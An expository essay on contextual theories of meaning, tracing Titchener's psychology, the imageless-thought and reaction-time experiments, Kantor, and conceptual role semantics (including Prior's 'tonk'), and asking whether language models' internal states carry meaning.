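# Meaning as context: from Titchener's psychology to the internal states of neural networks

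## What it means to say that meaning is context

Contextual theories of meaning hold that a representation gets its meaning from the other representations it occurs with or leads to, not from a direct tie to a thing in the world. A representation is a state, word or image that stands for something or carries information its owner uses. Examples are the English word "rain" and whatever happens in the head of someone who looks out of the window and thinks it is raining. The idea has appeared in several fields. The psychologist Edward Titchener published a version in 1909, and philosophers of mind later developed another based on the role a thought plays in reasoning. The software behind chatbots is now built on statistics about which words occur together.

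Most people start from the opposite view, that "rain" means what it does because it stands for the water that falls from clouds. Philosophers call this relation between a representation and what it is about reference. *Theories of Meaning* (2010), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how to build on it with the sentence "Barack Obama is a Democrat". The name "Barack Obama" refers to a man. The phrase "is a Democrat" refers to a function, a rule that returns "true" for members of the party and "false" for everyone else. Applying the function to the man determines whether the sentence is true. On a causal version of this view, an inner state is about rain if rain reliably causes it.

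The reference and causal theories of meaning each have a known difficulty. If, as in an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, the animals with hearts are exactly the animals with kidneys, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" refer to the same animals. But "every creature with a heart has a heart" is trivial, while "every creature with a heart has a kidney" is informative, and a person could easily believe one without the other. So the meaning of the phrases includes something beyond what they refer to. The causal theory has trouble explaining mistakes. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a state in a frog's brain that flies, and occasionally bees, set off. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about flies-or-bees, and the frog can never be wrong. These difficulties explain why people looked for other accounts of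 meaning, but they don't prove that meaning is context. Defenders of reference add a further layer of content, and defenders of causes say that a state is about what it has the function of detecting.

### Three kinds of context

"Context" could mean almost anything, and the theories differ over which surroundings count. The context of "rain", for example, might be its links to "wet", "cloud" and "umbrella".

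One kind of context is whatever occurs with the representation. The word "rain" appears near all three of those words in print and conversation, and the mental image of rain may bring a faint feeling of wetness. Such co-occurrences are easy to collect because one only has to count them. But "rain" also appears near "drought", and a count alone does not distinguish a word that goes with rain from one that means its absence.

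Another kind is what the representation leads to. Somebody who comes to think that it is raining will expect the pavement to be wet, and if she wants to stay dry she will reach for an umbrella. There are also links coming in, such as the one from the dark clouds that led her to expect rain. These links distinguish "wet" from "drought", because the thought of rain supports one and counts against the other. The philosopher Ned Block, whose encyclopedia entry *Semantics, conceptual role* (1998) is a standard short account of this approach, adds that the links include the effects a thought would have had if other things had been different, as well as the effects it does have. For example, a woman who owns no umbrella still has a thought that would lead her to reach for one if she owned one. A tally of co-occurrences doesn't contain links of that sort, at least not directly.

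Context can also mean the public practice in which people use a representation. They say "It's raining" to get someone to bring in the washing, or to excuse a late arrival, and they correct a child who calls the water from a garden sprinkler rain. If this is the context that matters, examining what is in one person's head would not reveal what the word means. Block describes the theory that meaning is role in thought as an extension of this older view that adds a symbol's role inside a brain or a computer to its use between people. The inner role can still continue without the public practice, as when a castaway keeps her inner links for years with nobody to correct her.

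How closely "umbrella" is related to "rain" depends on which kind of context we choose. In text, the two words are close neighbours. In reasoning they are further apart, because getting from rain to umbrellas also requires a wish to stay dry. In conversation, offering an umbrella is a good reply to "It's raining", whatever anyone infers from it.

### Words, inner states and speakers

"Meaning" can also refer either to what a speaker means or to what a word or sentence means. In *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment*, Westera and Boleda (2019) give the example "The red cat is chasing a mouse". A speaker might use this sentence about a cat with orange fur, a cat that somebody has painted, or, in the right setting, a red car driving behind a motorbike. What speakers mean by the sentence varies, but the sentence's own meaning stays fairly constant and limits what anyone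 can reasonably use it for. Their slogan is "words do not refer, speakers do". They argue that an account of word meaning can therefore leave out reference and truth without being worse for it, because these belong to what speakers do. This conclusion helps anyone who wants to derive word meanings from text alone, and they acknowledge that it goes against the standard view.

Inner states can also have meaning, which is usually called content. Westera and Boleda give a reason not to assume that a theory of word meaning also works for thoughts. A summary of how people use the word "cat" captures facts about the word, such as that it is a common noun and that speakers apply it to certain animals and sometimes to people. The concept of a cat captures facts about fur, legs and meowing. Being a cat entails being an animal, but being the word "cat" rules out being the word "animal".

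Researchers also disagree about which inner states are representations at all. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists apply the term "representation". On the loosest usage, any state that reliably varies with something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents her excitement. Stricter usages require that the system could use the information, or that it does. The loosest usage falls far short of settling what a state represents. For example, certain cells in the visual cortex fire at a border between light and dark. On correlation alone, such a cell represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of surface texture, all at once. One natural way to narrow this down is to look at what the rest of the brain does with the signal, which is one kind of context.

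Having content requires less than understanding does. A printed forecast means that it will rain tomorrow, though the paper understands nothing. In John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment that Block recounts, a man who knows no Chinese produces sensible replies in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols. Searle concludes that the man does not understand Chinese. His critics answer that the whole system does, including the man and the rules. Whoever is right, a Chinese reader can read the replies. A person can therefore hold that a machine's words have meaning and deny that the machine understands them, so it matters whether a question about machines is about meaning or understanding. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in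 some non-trivial sense. That figure does not show how many of them would have agreed that the model's states have content.

Whether language models have conscious experience is a separate question. Millière and Buckner find wide agreement that present models are probably not conscious. The reasons given are that the models lack certain feedback loops, a central workspace that pools information, or, for some, a living body. None of these reasons obviously bears on whether a state inside the model is about rain. Some authors reject this separation and reserve "representation" for states that take part in conscious, deliberate activities such as planning and imagining. In their view, language models have no representations.

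### Two projects called semantics

Block distinguishes two projects that share the name "semantics". Linguistic semantics describes what particular expressions mean and how those meanings combine in longer expressions. Metaphysical semantics investigates what it is about people that gives their words and thoughts their meanings. The Stanford entry *Theories of Meaning* uses the corresponding terms "semantic" and "metasemantic", and illustrates the difference with an anthropologist who studies table manners. She might write down a distant community's rules about which acts at table are rude and which are polite. Or she might ask how any set of rules comes to govern a group of people, which a complete list of the rules would not explain.

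For "rain", the descriptive project might yield the meaning "water that falls from clouds in drops" and an account of how the word contributes to the meaning of "It will rain or snow". The explanatory project is then to work out why these four letters have that meaning among English speakers, rather than another or none.

The contextual thesis is an answer to the explanatory question, which removes some of its apparent paradox. Someone who accepts it can agree that "rain" refers to rain and keep every dictionary entry as it stands, but she denies that the reference comes first and explains the rest. The thesis competes with other explanatory theories, some of which are listed in Block's draft of the same entry, *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (1997): causal theories of reference, theories that appeal to evolution, and theories on which a state's content is whatever it varies with. A linguist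 can work without choosing among these, and the contextual thesis in turn has little to offer a linguist who wants to know how the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words.

The draft also distinguishes two claims that the published entry conflates. The weaker claim is that a state has content at all because it plays a role in a system, and the stronger is that this role determines which content it has. Someone could accept the weaker claim about rain thoughts and still think that actual rain is needed to make them thoughts about rain.

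### Evidence of meaning, or meaning itself

Context could be evidence of meaning, as a wet pavement is evidence of rain, or it could be the meaning itself, as drops falling from a cloud are rain.

In *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research* (2008), the linguist Alessandro Lenci distinguishes the two positions as they apply to words in text. On the weak position, a word's meaning, whatever that may be, determines which surroundings suit the word, so a researcher can work back from the surroundings to the meaning. Lenci's example is Beth Levin's work on English verbs. Levin grouped verbs by the sentence patterns they allow, then looked for the shared meaning that would explain the pattern. On the strong position, the surroundings explain the meaning. Lenci cites research on the verb "cause", which tends to occur with bad events (one causes damage more often than delight).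 According to the researchers, that tendency shapes the verb's meaning and gives readers expectations about what comes next.

Even this is a claim about how people come to grasp meanings. Repeated encounters with a word could cause a person to understand it without being what that understanding consists of, much as a teacher can cause a pupil to know French without being part of that knowledge. Westera and Boleda go further and identify the meaning of an expression with an abstraction over its uses. Sahlgren (2008) also argues that representations derived from a word's surroundings are complete accounts of linguistic meaning, provided one grants the assumptions of the approach, which is a large condition because those assumptions are about what meaning is.

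Both the strong and the weak position predict that a program that has only counted neighbouring words could predict which words people will judge similar, so its success does not favour either one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Distributional Semantics* concludes that people probably do learn a good deal about words from co-occurrence, but that how this fits into a theory of meaning remains unknown. Two words with the same contexts but different meanings would be better evidence for deciding between the positions. Such a pair would refute the strong position, while the weak one could tolerate it as an exception because it requires only a correlation between context and meaning.

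### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections with numerical weights. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. Millière and Buckner describe how the transformer, the usual design, computes its predictions from text.

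Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. At this point "rain" gets the same vector whatever the text is about.

A word's vector starts out the same in every text, and the network's layers then change it according to context. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes how relevant the other tokens in the text are to each token, and mixes information from them into that token's vector in proportion to their relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" can take up information from "class". Each layer runs many of these operations in parallel, and some specialise, for example in matching verbs to their subjects. After a few dozen layers, the vector for "rain" in a report of an abandoned cricket match differs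 from the one in a poem about grief.

From the vector at the last position the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In symbols, the output is

P(tᵢ | t₁, t₂, …, tᵢ₋₁),

the probability that token tᵢ comes next, given all the tokens before it. After "The sky went dark and it began to", a model might give "rain" 0.7, "snow" 0.1 and "umbrella" next to nothing, even though "umbrella" is one of the commonest neighbours of "rain". To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the whole procedure again.

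The weights come from training. An algorithm runs the network over an enormous body of text and, after each prediction, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. To make a chatbot, engineers then train the network further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding from this that a trained model only predicts tokens. The training objective shaped the network but does not fully describe what happens inside it.

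Inside a neural network, vectors alter other vectors. If the network was trained only on text, it has had no direct contact with the things the text describes, such as rain. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that this matters less than it seems to. People understand "postage stamp" without having considered stamps made of glass or stamps bigger than a house, and would recognise either by its links to payment, letters and delivery. If meaning comes from links of this kind, neither a network's design nor its training data can settle whether its states have meaning. One would have to examine how those states affect one another. This raises the question of whether, if the contextual thesis is true, rich relations among a network's states are enough to give them meaning.

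## Titchener's theory: the meaning of an idea is the ideas that accompany it

Titchener, who taught at Cornell University, held that everything in the mind, including thought, is made up of sensations, images and feelings. An image can be a remembered tune or the imagined feel of lifting a cup, as well as a picture. Critics complained that this left out thought, and in March 1909 he answered them in five lectures at the University of Illinois. In *Lectures on the Experimental Psychology of the Thought-Processes*, Titchener (1909) argues that an idea gets its meaning from its context, which is whatever else is going on in the person's mind and body when the idea occurs.

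Titchener's evidence was mostly introspection, or observing and reporting on his own mind. When he thought about the progress of science, he saw the tide coming in over a rocky beach he had known as a child, with deep pools in some places and long fingers of water running ahead in others. The same picture could come to him when he remembered an afternoon's walk. It was no vaguer when it stood for science than when it stood for the walk, so nobody could have told from the picture alone which it meant. On his theory, its meaning depended on the ideas that accompanied it.

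### How an idea picks up a meaning

For Titchener, an idea taken alone is just an event in the mind. A psychologist can describe its colour or pitch, how sharp it is, and how near it is to the centre of attention, but little else. It gains a meaning when other mental events join it because of the situation the person is in. Suppose a farmer and a cricketer wake to the same rain drumming on the roof. The farmer feels his shoulders loosen, and the words "the barley" run through his head. The cricketer feels her stomach sink and pictures the covers on the pitch. On this theory, these feelings, words and images are part of what the sound means to each of them.

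"Situation" is a technical term here. Sights and sounds form a situation only if the creature is ready to respond to some of them in particular. So the meaning of the drumming depends partly on the hearer's concerns, such as a field of barley or a match at eleven.

Titchener thought that the first animals responded to whatever they met with a posture, such as bracing or shrinking back. In his view, the feel of that posture, which psychologists call kinaesthesis, was the earliest context and so the earliest meaning. As animals came to have images as well as sensations, a picture, a sound or a twinge in the gut could also serve as meaning. Titchener eventually allowed that any mental process might be the meaning of any other.

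Titchener thought bodily attitudes and words were the two most important kinds of context. He believed that words began as gestures and so were context from the start. But a word is also a sound, and later a mark on paper, and a person can attend to the sound or the mark itself. Someone who reads "rain" silently may see the printed shape and hear the word in her head, and Titchener was willing to say that the inner sound is the meaning of the printed shape.

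The conscious context can also disappear. Titchener's examples are a reader skimming page after page, a musician playing a piece in a particular key, and a dinner guest speaking a different language to each neighbour. He doubted that meaning had to be conscious in such cases, because the brain's settled habits could carry it. His most careful example came from his own attempts to recognise shades of grey. Sometimes the recognition consisted of a quiver in the stomach. At other times he recognised the grey and found nothing else in his mind, no word, no mood and no bodily feeling.

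Titchener accepted that recognising a grey feels different from failing to recognise one, but he did not think recognition had to involve an extra experience. He reported that failing to recognise a grey produced plenty of conscious activity, while recognising one sometimes produced none. He said this tentatively, as something he believed true of himself that others would have to confirm. If he was right, "meaning is context" describes only the meanings that appear in consciousness, and familiar meanings need not appear there.

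### Whether two ideas can make one meaning

Titchener had encountered the objection that one mental event can't be the meaning of another, because two ideas remain two ideas however closely they occur together. He replied that two ideas do make a meaning when one is the other's context. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the combination impossible in principle, since separate things can together form something new, as two people can form a marriage.

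The reply still leaves open which accompaniments matter, and Titchener himself describes an awkward case. He reports that he never sat down to read, write or think out a problem without hearing music in his head, usually orchestral music with a lot of woodwind, since he was fond of the oboe. Yet presumably no paragraph of psychology ever meant an oboe tune to him, and he said that he was not aware of making any use of the music.

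Titchener could exclude the music because his definition requires the context to join the idea through the situation, and he heard the oboe whatever he was reading. That seems right, but then the person's readiness to respond is what makes an accompaniment meaningful, and the accompaniment itself looks more like a sign of that readiness. Silent reading raises the same problem. A woman who can pronounce Finnish but doesn't understand it can sound out a whole page in her head. She has the inner speech that is supposed to give the page its meaning, yet she has no idea what it says. Titchener would have to answer that she lacks the right preparation.

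Titchener's theory also risks a regress. If the picture of the tide needs a context before it can mean the progress of science, then the words and feelings in that context seem to need contexts of their own, since they are mental events too. In Titchener's account, the regress can end in postures and brain habits. A crouching animal doesn't have to interpret its crouch for the crouch to be a response to danger. This is a reasonable answer, but the regress then ends in something the animal does, which is very different from one idea accompanying another.

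Titchener might have refused to join this argument. He distinguished the logical meaning of an idea from the mental process that carries it, and said that psychology describes the process. Weld, a Cornell colleague, added in *Meaning and Process as Distinguished by the Reaction Method* (1917) that the theory had never treated the accompanying process as even a representation of the logical meaning. On this reading the objection doesn't apply, because the theory doesn't claim that a sinking stomach is what "rain" means. But the theory also doesn't explain why a thought is about rain. It describes what happens in people when they mean or understand something, and doesn't answer Block's explanatory question of what gives thoughts their contents.

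### The dispute over thought without images

Titchener's critics drew on experiments at the University of Würzburg, where psychologists gave people small intellectual tasks and asked them to describe what had gone through their minds. The subjects often reported thoughts in which they could identify no picture, word or bodily feeling. The experimenters called some of these states *Bewusstseinslagen*, or conscious attitudes. Titchener acknowledged that Alfred Binet in France and Robert Woodworth in the United States had independently reached the same general conclusion, that the usual textbook description of thinking was inadequate.

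People who accepted thoughts without images disagreed about what the thoughts were. Margaret Washburn's *Movement and Mental Imagery* (1916) records a bold version in which every notion and judgement has its own quality in consciousness, which cannot be analysed further. On this view, a meaning differs from an image "as red differs from cold". G. F. Stout, a British philosopher and psychologist whom James Angell quotes in *Imageless Thought* (1911), took the middle position that an idea always includes an image, but the meaning the image conveys is the more important constituent.

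Titchener looked for imageless thoughts in himself and found more bodily feelings. He noticed that he sat down differently at his typewriter to plan a lecture, to answer the day's business letters and to write to a close friend. His back and leg muscles, his breathing, his face and what his hands did between keystrokes all differed. He thought instruments could record many of these differences. He had also examined doubt, hesitation, belief and the state of having a word on the tip of his tongue, and had found that everything in them had some sensory character, though he admitted the analysis was rough.

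Small words such as "if" and "but" were a harder case, since they have no obvious image. Titchener had one for "but". He had once sat on a platform behind an emphatic lecturer who often used the word, and ever since, his feeling of "but" had included a glimpse of a bald crown, a fringe of hair and a massive black shoulder, all moving down across his field of view from northwest to southeast. He also felt a movement, as if he were acting the word out.

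Titchener quotes Washburn, who traced the feeling of "but" to animals that got signals to do two incompatible things at once and were left in a baffled, suspended posture. She thought that what remains of that feeling today resists analysis. He accepted this origin but rejected her conclusion, remarking that a professor of psychology in an American university can feel the suspended posture perfectly well. He conceded that his own experience of "but" mattered only for the study of individuals, and that a relational word could send his thoughts in a new direction with nothing in consciousness to represent the relation, like the button on a barrel organ that changes the tune.

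Narziss Ach, another of the German experimenters, had proposed that an imageless awareness is the combined effect of many associated ideas, each excited too faintly to notice. Titchener doubted that such faint excitations could add up. A person in a wood can hear a mass of caterpillars feeding when no single caterpillar is audible, but those sounds are all alike, while the faintly excited ideas are all different. He preferred to think that other people's imageless attitudes were old images or bodily feelings that had become uniform through use, as a patterned surface fades to a single tone when the eye adapts to it.

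This made the dispute very hard to settle. Titchener could call the imageless thought a Würzburg subject reported an image that had lost its detail, and a Würzburg psychologist could call the tightening Titchener reported in his back a by-product of the thought. The only evidence either had was introspection, his own or his subjects'. Titchener suggested tracing how a full image decays into a featureless attitude within one person, but warned that the change would often come in jumps and leave no intermediate stages. Humphrey (1951), in *Thinking*, still rated the Würzburg work as the most massive, sustained and acute experimental attack on thought that anyone had made. He thought the underlying question was whether experience can be built up from what the separate senses supply.

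### Timing meanings and images

Moore (1915), in *The temporal relations of meaning and imagery*, tried to get around the conflict between introspective reports by timing people's reactions. Moore reasoned that if the image that follows a word is the word's meaning, or produces it, nobody should grasp the meaning before having the image. By Weld's account, Moore showed people the printed names of familiar things, such as a tree, shears or a fork. In some trials they reacted as soon as they understood the word, and in others as soon as they had a visual image of the object. Further experiments compared reactions to an object's purpose with reactions to an image of using it, and reactions to a drawing's meaning with reactions to its name. Reactions to meaning were almost always faster, and Moore rejected the context theory.

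The reports Moore collected also suggest a gap between images and meanings. One person who saw the word for "funnel" imagined grasping a funnel and setting it over an opening. He thought of a funnel as a thing for pouring liquid through, but the movement he imagined didn't include any pouring. When Oswald Külpe, the founder of the Würzburg laboratory, read the word for "candle", the word for "light" came to him at once. He insisted that this was only another word and that the meaning covered every possible candle.

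Weld's experiment used the same basic method with different words. He chose 29 that his observers didn't know, such as *peruke*, *burin*, *costrel* and *hippogriff*, and taught them with pen-and-ink drawings of the objects. Once an observer could get through the list without help, Weld began timing the responses. When a word appeared, a chronoscope ran until the observer responded at a lip key. Before each word, Weld said whether to react to the meaning or to a visual image, and he reversed the instruction for that word in the next series.

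His first two observers, graduate students whom he calls D and R, gave opposite results. D was faster for images, averaging 1,381.4 milliseconds against 1,481.5 for meaning, while R was faster for meaning, averaging 582.9 against 669.6 for images. Each average rests on more than 150 reactions, and Weld put the probability that the difference was genuine at 96% for D and 100%, presumably after rounding, for R. R was much more consistent and was faster for meaning in all eleven series. D was faster for images in eight series out of twelve, and four words that gave D special trouble shifted the results of some series by most of a second.

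Weld explained the contrast by asking the observers what they had been doing. R followed the instructions literally. When asked for meaning, R reacted on first knowing anything about the word, and when asked for an image, R waited until one appeared, though it was sometimes the wrong one. D treated both tasks as tasks about meaning. When asked for an image, D checked that it showed the right object, and when asked for meaning, D waited until the word and the pictured object seemed to belong together, which took extra time.

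Weld based his main criticism of Moore on these reports. Moore had asked his observers for an image of the object that a word named, and they described a rocking chair, part of a rake or an ox's head. An observer describing the image as a mental event would have said that it was hazy, scrappy or colourless. So, according to Weld, Moore had timed one kind of meaning against another, rather than meanings against images. Moore had also used familiar words, which by Titchener's account should have lost their conscious context, and he had not checked that the image he timed carried the meaning he timed.

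The complaint about the instructions is fair, and it also applies to "react to the meaning." Weld added a third observer, F, an instructor in psychology, and told him to react to the first meaning of any kind he noticed. From all three sets of reports, Weld distinguished seven kinds of meaning.

| What the word meant at the moment of reaction | Example | What accompanied it |
|---|---|---|
| It is familiar | The observer had the word yesterday | A diffuse "glow" |
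| It has a meaning within reach | F felt "all right" to get it | Relaxation, mostly in the eye muscles |
| It is a thing that gives this sort of feel | *Poulaine*: F's attitude to men in tights and pointed slippers | A conscious attitude, mostly unanalysed |
| It is this kind of movement | *Mace*: striking | A felt or imagined movement |
| It is that object | *Aquaemanale*: something with a spigot | A visual image, often of one striking part |
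| It is this name | *Peruke*: "wig" | The familiar word |
| The word and the object go together | D's standard for a meaning | The word and the image side by side |

The kinds of meaning arrived at very different speeds. In F's first series, feeling "all right" to get a meaning took 624 milliseconds on average, and having the object in mind took 1,403. Whether meaning comes before imagery therefore depends a good deal on which kind of meaning the person settles for. Weld then paired each kind with the experience that was supposed to carry it. Familiarity took 540 milliseconds and its glow took 559. Feeling "all right" took 602 and the relaxation took 684. Grasping the meaning in a fuller sense took 726, while the image or bodily feeling took 617. Each of these figures comes from nine or ten reactions by one man.

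Three observers are very few, and these were not naive. All were psychologists or training to be, and F had served in earlier experiments on meaning. Weld was also defending the theory of a colleague at the same university. Weld admitted that readers might think the matched comparisons too few to support any conclusion. Edward Tolman, later famous for his work on learning in rats, took up the same question in *More concerning the temporal relations of meaning and imagery* (Tolman, 1917), which appeared after Weld had finished writing.

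### Whether the theory could have failed

Weld concluded that nothing in his results conflicted with the context theory, but it is hard to think of reaction times that he would have counted against it. He explained D's slower reactions to meaning by saying that D was connecting the word with a picture, and R's faster ones by saying that R was waiting for an image under the other instruction. Weld also suggested that people may react more quickly to meanings simply because they do it all day. If so, even a perfectly matched pair of times would not show which event came first.

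R's early series were more of a problem. In the second and fourth series, visual images came with 21 of R's 27 meanings, yet R still reacted faster to meaning than to imagery. This shouldn't have happened if the image was the meaning. Weld proposed in a footnote that R had often reacted to the feeling of being able to get the image, before the image arrived, and R agreed that this was possible. That may be right, but Weld was guessing at what R had reacted to after the times had been recorded.

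These explanations rely on Titchener's claim that a meaning need not be conscious. He published it six years before Moore's work, with his greys as evidence, so he didn't invent it to escape Moore. The claim also predicts that many conscious ideas will accompany a new word at first, and fewer as the person gets used to it. Weld was therefore right to insist on unfamiliar words, and the results fit the prediction fairly well. In R's last two series, visual images accompanied only 8 of 29 meanings, and at times R couldn't report how the meaning had come at all. F's meanings likewise came slowly at first, with a pictured object, and later came quickly, as little more than a feeling.

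This is only weak support for Titchener. Weld had taught the words with pictures and had told his observers to avoid learning them through words or movements, so we would expect pictures to come to mind early on. The fading doesn't favour Titchener much either, because someone who thinks that images help us learn a word but are no part of its meaning would also expect them to disappear with practice.

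The theory would be hard to defend if people understood a new word the first time they met it, with nothing else in mind. But Titchener let any mental process serve as context, even one so faint that it is almost unconscious, and an observer who searches hard enough for a faint feeling will probably find one. If the observer finds none, Titchener could say that a habit of the brain carries the meaning. Either allowance might be reasonable alone, but together they mean that almost no introspective report, and no reaction time, could have counted against him.

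### Contexts outside the mind

Humphrey thought many of the difficulties about meaning arose because psychologists had almost forgotten that a human being is a biological system in a biological environment. This isn't quite fair to Titchener, whose account begins with an organism facing a situation. But Titchener then looked for the meaning in what the organism felt, and other writers of the time saw no need to do so.

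C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards, in *The Meaning of Meaning* (1923), kept the word "context" but used it for a cluster of events that recurs in much the same form. Some of these events can be outside the mind. One of their examples is striking a match. A person who has struck many matches has repeatedly experienced the scrape, the expectation of a flame and the flame. These experiences leave a trace, so that when she hears the scrape again, it alone is enough to make her expect a flame. The scrape is then a sign of the flame. Her expectation is about a flame because scrapes, expectations and flames have occurred together in such clusters, and it is true if a flame follows.

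Unlike Titchener's theory, this one connects a thought to something in the world and allows the thought to be wrong, as when the match is damp. It also doesn't require the woman to picture a flame. Its weak point is how it determines what the sign stands for. Striking a match regularly produces a smell as well as a flame, so if only regular recurrence matters, the scrape should be as much a sign of the smell as of the flame. It could be a sign of both, but then her thought would be less definite than it seems to be when she is trying to light a candle.

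The American psychologist Kantor had made a different change in 1921, in *An Objective Interpretation of Meanings*. He held that a meaning is a response that prepares the way for another response, rather than any kind of content, whether an image in the mind or a twitch in a muscle. When a train driver recognizes a signal light, his perception is a meaning because it sets off the movements that stop the train. Kantor noted that a child explains a table as something "to put something on", and thought that nearly all definitions could be put in terms of how people react to things.

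This account can accommodate Titchener's oboe. The music accompanied his reading but, as far as he could tell, made no difference to what he did, so it would not be part of the meaning. Kantor explains a state's meaning by its effects, whereas Titchener explained it by the ideas that accompany the state. In that respect Kantor is closer to the later conceptual role theories, which also locate meaning in relations among mental states.

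Thoughts about absent things need more explanation, since there is nothing present to respond to. Kantor proposed that people keep the responses they acquired in earlier dealings with a thing, and that something else can set them off in a reduced form. His own thoughts of the city of Washington always brought a hint of fatigue, because his first visit had been an exhausting round of sightseeing. Kantor said the fatigue didn't need to resemble Washington, because a response stands for a thing through its connection with the thing and its effect on what the person does next.

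The definition is very broad, and Kantor accepted that any response that sets up another is a meaning, even in a habit. Picking up a shoelace would then be a meaning, because it leads to tying the shoe. But he thought people could have a concept of something only if they had some personal experience of the facts in question, even though they acquire most of their important concepts indirectly, by reading and hearing about things. Someone without that experience has only "verbal substitutes", and Kantor believed that almost every teacher had met students who relied on these.

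## Conceptual role: meaning as a place in a system of thought

Like Kantor, conceptual role theorists are interested in what a state leads to, but they restrict this interest to thinking. They hold that a representation gets its meaning from how a person arrives at it and what it leads her to think and do. Ludwig Wittgenstein had already identified the meaning of a word with its use, and Wilfrid Sellars had made inference the most important kind of use. From the 1970s, Gilbert Harman, Hartry Field, Ned Block and others applied the idea to states inside a thinker's head. Their theories didn't need introspection, because a state can affect a person's reasoning whether or not she notices it.

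### The rules for "and"

The easiest word for these theories is "and". Anyone who understands it will accept three inferences:

- from P and Q, taken separately, to "P and Q"
- from "P and Q" to P
- from "P and Q" to Q

Logicians call the first an introduction rule, because it brings the word in, and the other two elimination rules. These inferences seem basic, in that people find them compelling without deriving them from anything else.

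The rules also seem to fix what "and" means. Suppose they never lead from a truth to a falsehood. By the introduction rule, "It is cold and it is wet" is true whenever both halves are true. By the elimination rules, it can't be true when either half is false, because we could then infer a falsehood from it. This covers every case without anyone having to say what "and" stands for. The rules also allow only one meaning. If the French word "et" obeys the same rules, anyone who accepts "P and Q" can infer "P" and "Q" separately, then combine them into "P et Q", and she can get from "P et Q" to "P and Q" in the same way.

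The word "but" also obeys these rules. We can infer each half of "It is cold but dry" from the whole, and on most accounts the whole is true if both halves are. However, English speakers use "but" only when they see some contrast. If that contrast is part of the word's meaning, as Titchener thought when he looked for a special feeling of "but", then the word's role must include more than these three inferences.

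Harman turned the rules into a psychological account in a paper included in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*. He distinguished logic, which describes what follows from what, from reasoning, which is about what to believe. Someone who notices that her beliefs imply something absurd may sensibly drop one of them. So Harman said that P and R immediately imply Q for a person only if, when she accepts P and R and considers Q, she is strongly disposed to accept Q unless she gives up P or R. On this account, a concept expresses "and" if it joins two thoughts into a third, where the two together immediately imply the third and the third immediately implies each of them.

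Harman credited the philosopher Scott Soames with noticing a problem with this test when someone accepts whatever is probable enough. Suppose she accepts any claim that is at least 90% likely. If two independent claims are each 90% likely, she accepts both, but not "P and Q", which is only 81% likely. By Harman's test she would lack the concept of "and", which seems wrong. Harman replied that people don't form beliefs by probability alone.

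### Tonk

In 1960 Arthur Prior invented a word, "tonk", to show that rules can't give a word its meaning. It has two rules:

- from P to "P tonk Q"
- from "P tonk Q" to Q

From "2 and 2 are 4" we may infer "2 and 2 are 4 tonk 2 and 2 are 5", and from that, "2 and 2 are 5". Any claim follows from any other in the same two steps. If rules of inference were enough to give a word a meaning, "tonk" would have one. One conclusion drawn from this is that we must know what a word means before we can judge which inferences it permits.

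The argument used for "and" also shows why no meaning of "tonk" could make both of its rules safe. If P is true and Q is false, the first rule requires "P tonk Q" to be true, while the second requires it to be false.

Nuel Belnap replied in 1962 that a new word's rules must fit the language it joins. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* explains that the rules must not let anyone derive a statement in the old vocabulary that they couldn't derive before. Logicians call an addition that passes this test a conservative extension. "And" passes because its rules let us derive from "P and Q" only P and Q, which we already needed to derive "P and Q" itself. "Tonk" fails because it lets us derive "2 and 2 are 5", which doesn't contain the new word and which nobody could derive without it.

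Belnap compared "tonk" to a bad definition in arithmetic, which Murphy (2016) recounts. Define a new operation on fractions by adding the tops and adding the bottoms:

a/b ? c/d = (a + c)/(b + d).

Then 1/1 ? 1/2 is 2/3. But 1/2 is the same number as 2/4, and 1/1 ? 2/4 is 3/5, so 2/3 would have to equal 3/5. This definition conflicts with what we had already settled about fractions, but that is no reason to reject other definitions.

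This is a good reply to Prior, since Belnap's test depends only on what follows from what, not on already knowing what a word means. But it makes a word's legitimacy depend on the rest of the language. Romero Rodríguez observes that "tonk" causes trouble where inferences form chains, so that whatever follows from a consequence of P also follows from P. Belnap had noted that the rules might be harmless under a different notion of consequence. *The Meaning of Tonk* explores a logic without such chains, in which "tonk" can have a meaning.

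Some real words also seem to fail the test. "Boche" is an old insult for Germans, and Michael Dummett suggested that its rules lead from "he is German" to "he is Boche" and then to "he is cruel". This explains what is wrong with the word. But Timothy Williamson objected that people who would never make those inferences still understand the insult, which is why they find it offensive. So understanding a word can't always be a readiness to make the inferences that give it its meaning. It might instead be knowing which inferences the word's users make, but then we need an account of that knowledge.

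### Perception, action and ordinary concepts

Unlike "and", the words "red" and "water" refer to things, so Harman's theory includes links to perception and action as well as links between thoughts. A concept is the concept of red partly because people use it when they see red things, and another is the concept of danger partly because of its effect on what people do. Inference matters for colours too, since people can infer that something red at a certain place and time isn't also green there, or that a green fruit may be unripe. Harman thought inference matters more for shapes and numbers, though we still know what a triangle looks like. The meaning of "because" may depend entirely on inference, since people often infer something from the fact that it would explain what they already know.

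Perception alone wouldn't be enough for having a concept. A thermostat responds reliably to temperature without having any idea of warmth, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it lacks knowledge of what follows from something being warm. Somebody with the concept of red knows that a red thing is coloured and isn't blue. Block adds that Newton's terms "force", "mass" and "momentum" can be defined only in terms of one another, so students learn them together, by using them to solve problems. Similarly, to understand what "principle" meant in the abandoned theories of eighteenth-century chemistry, a modern chemist has to learn to reason with the word roughly as chemists did then.

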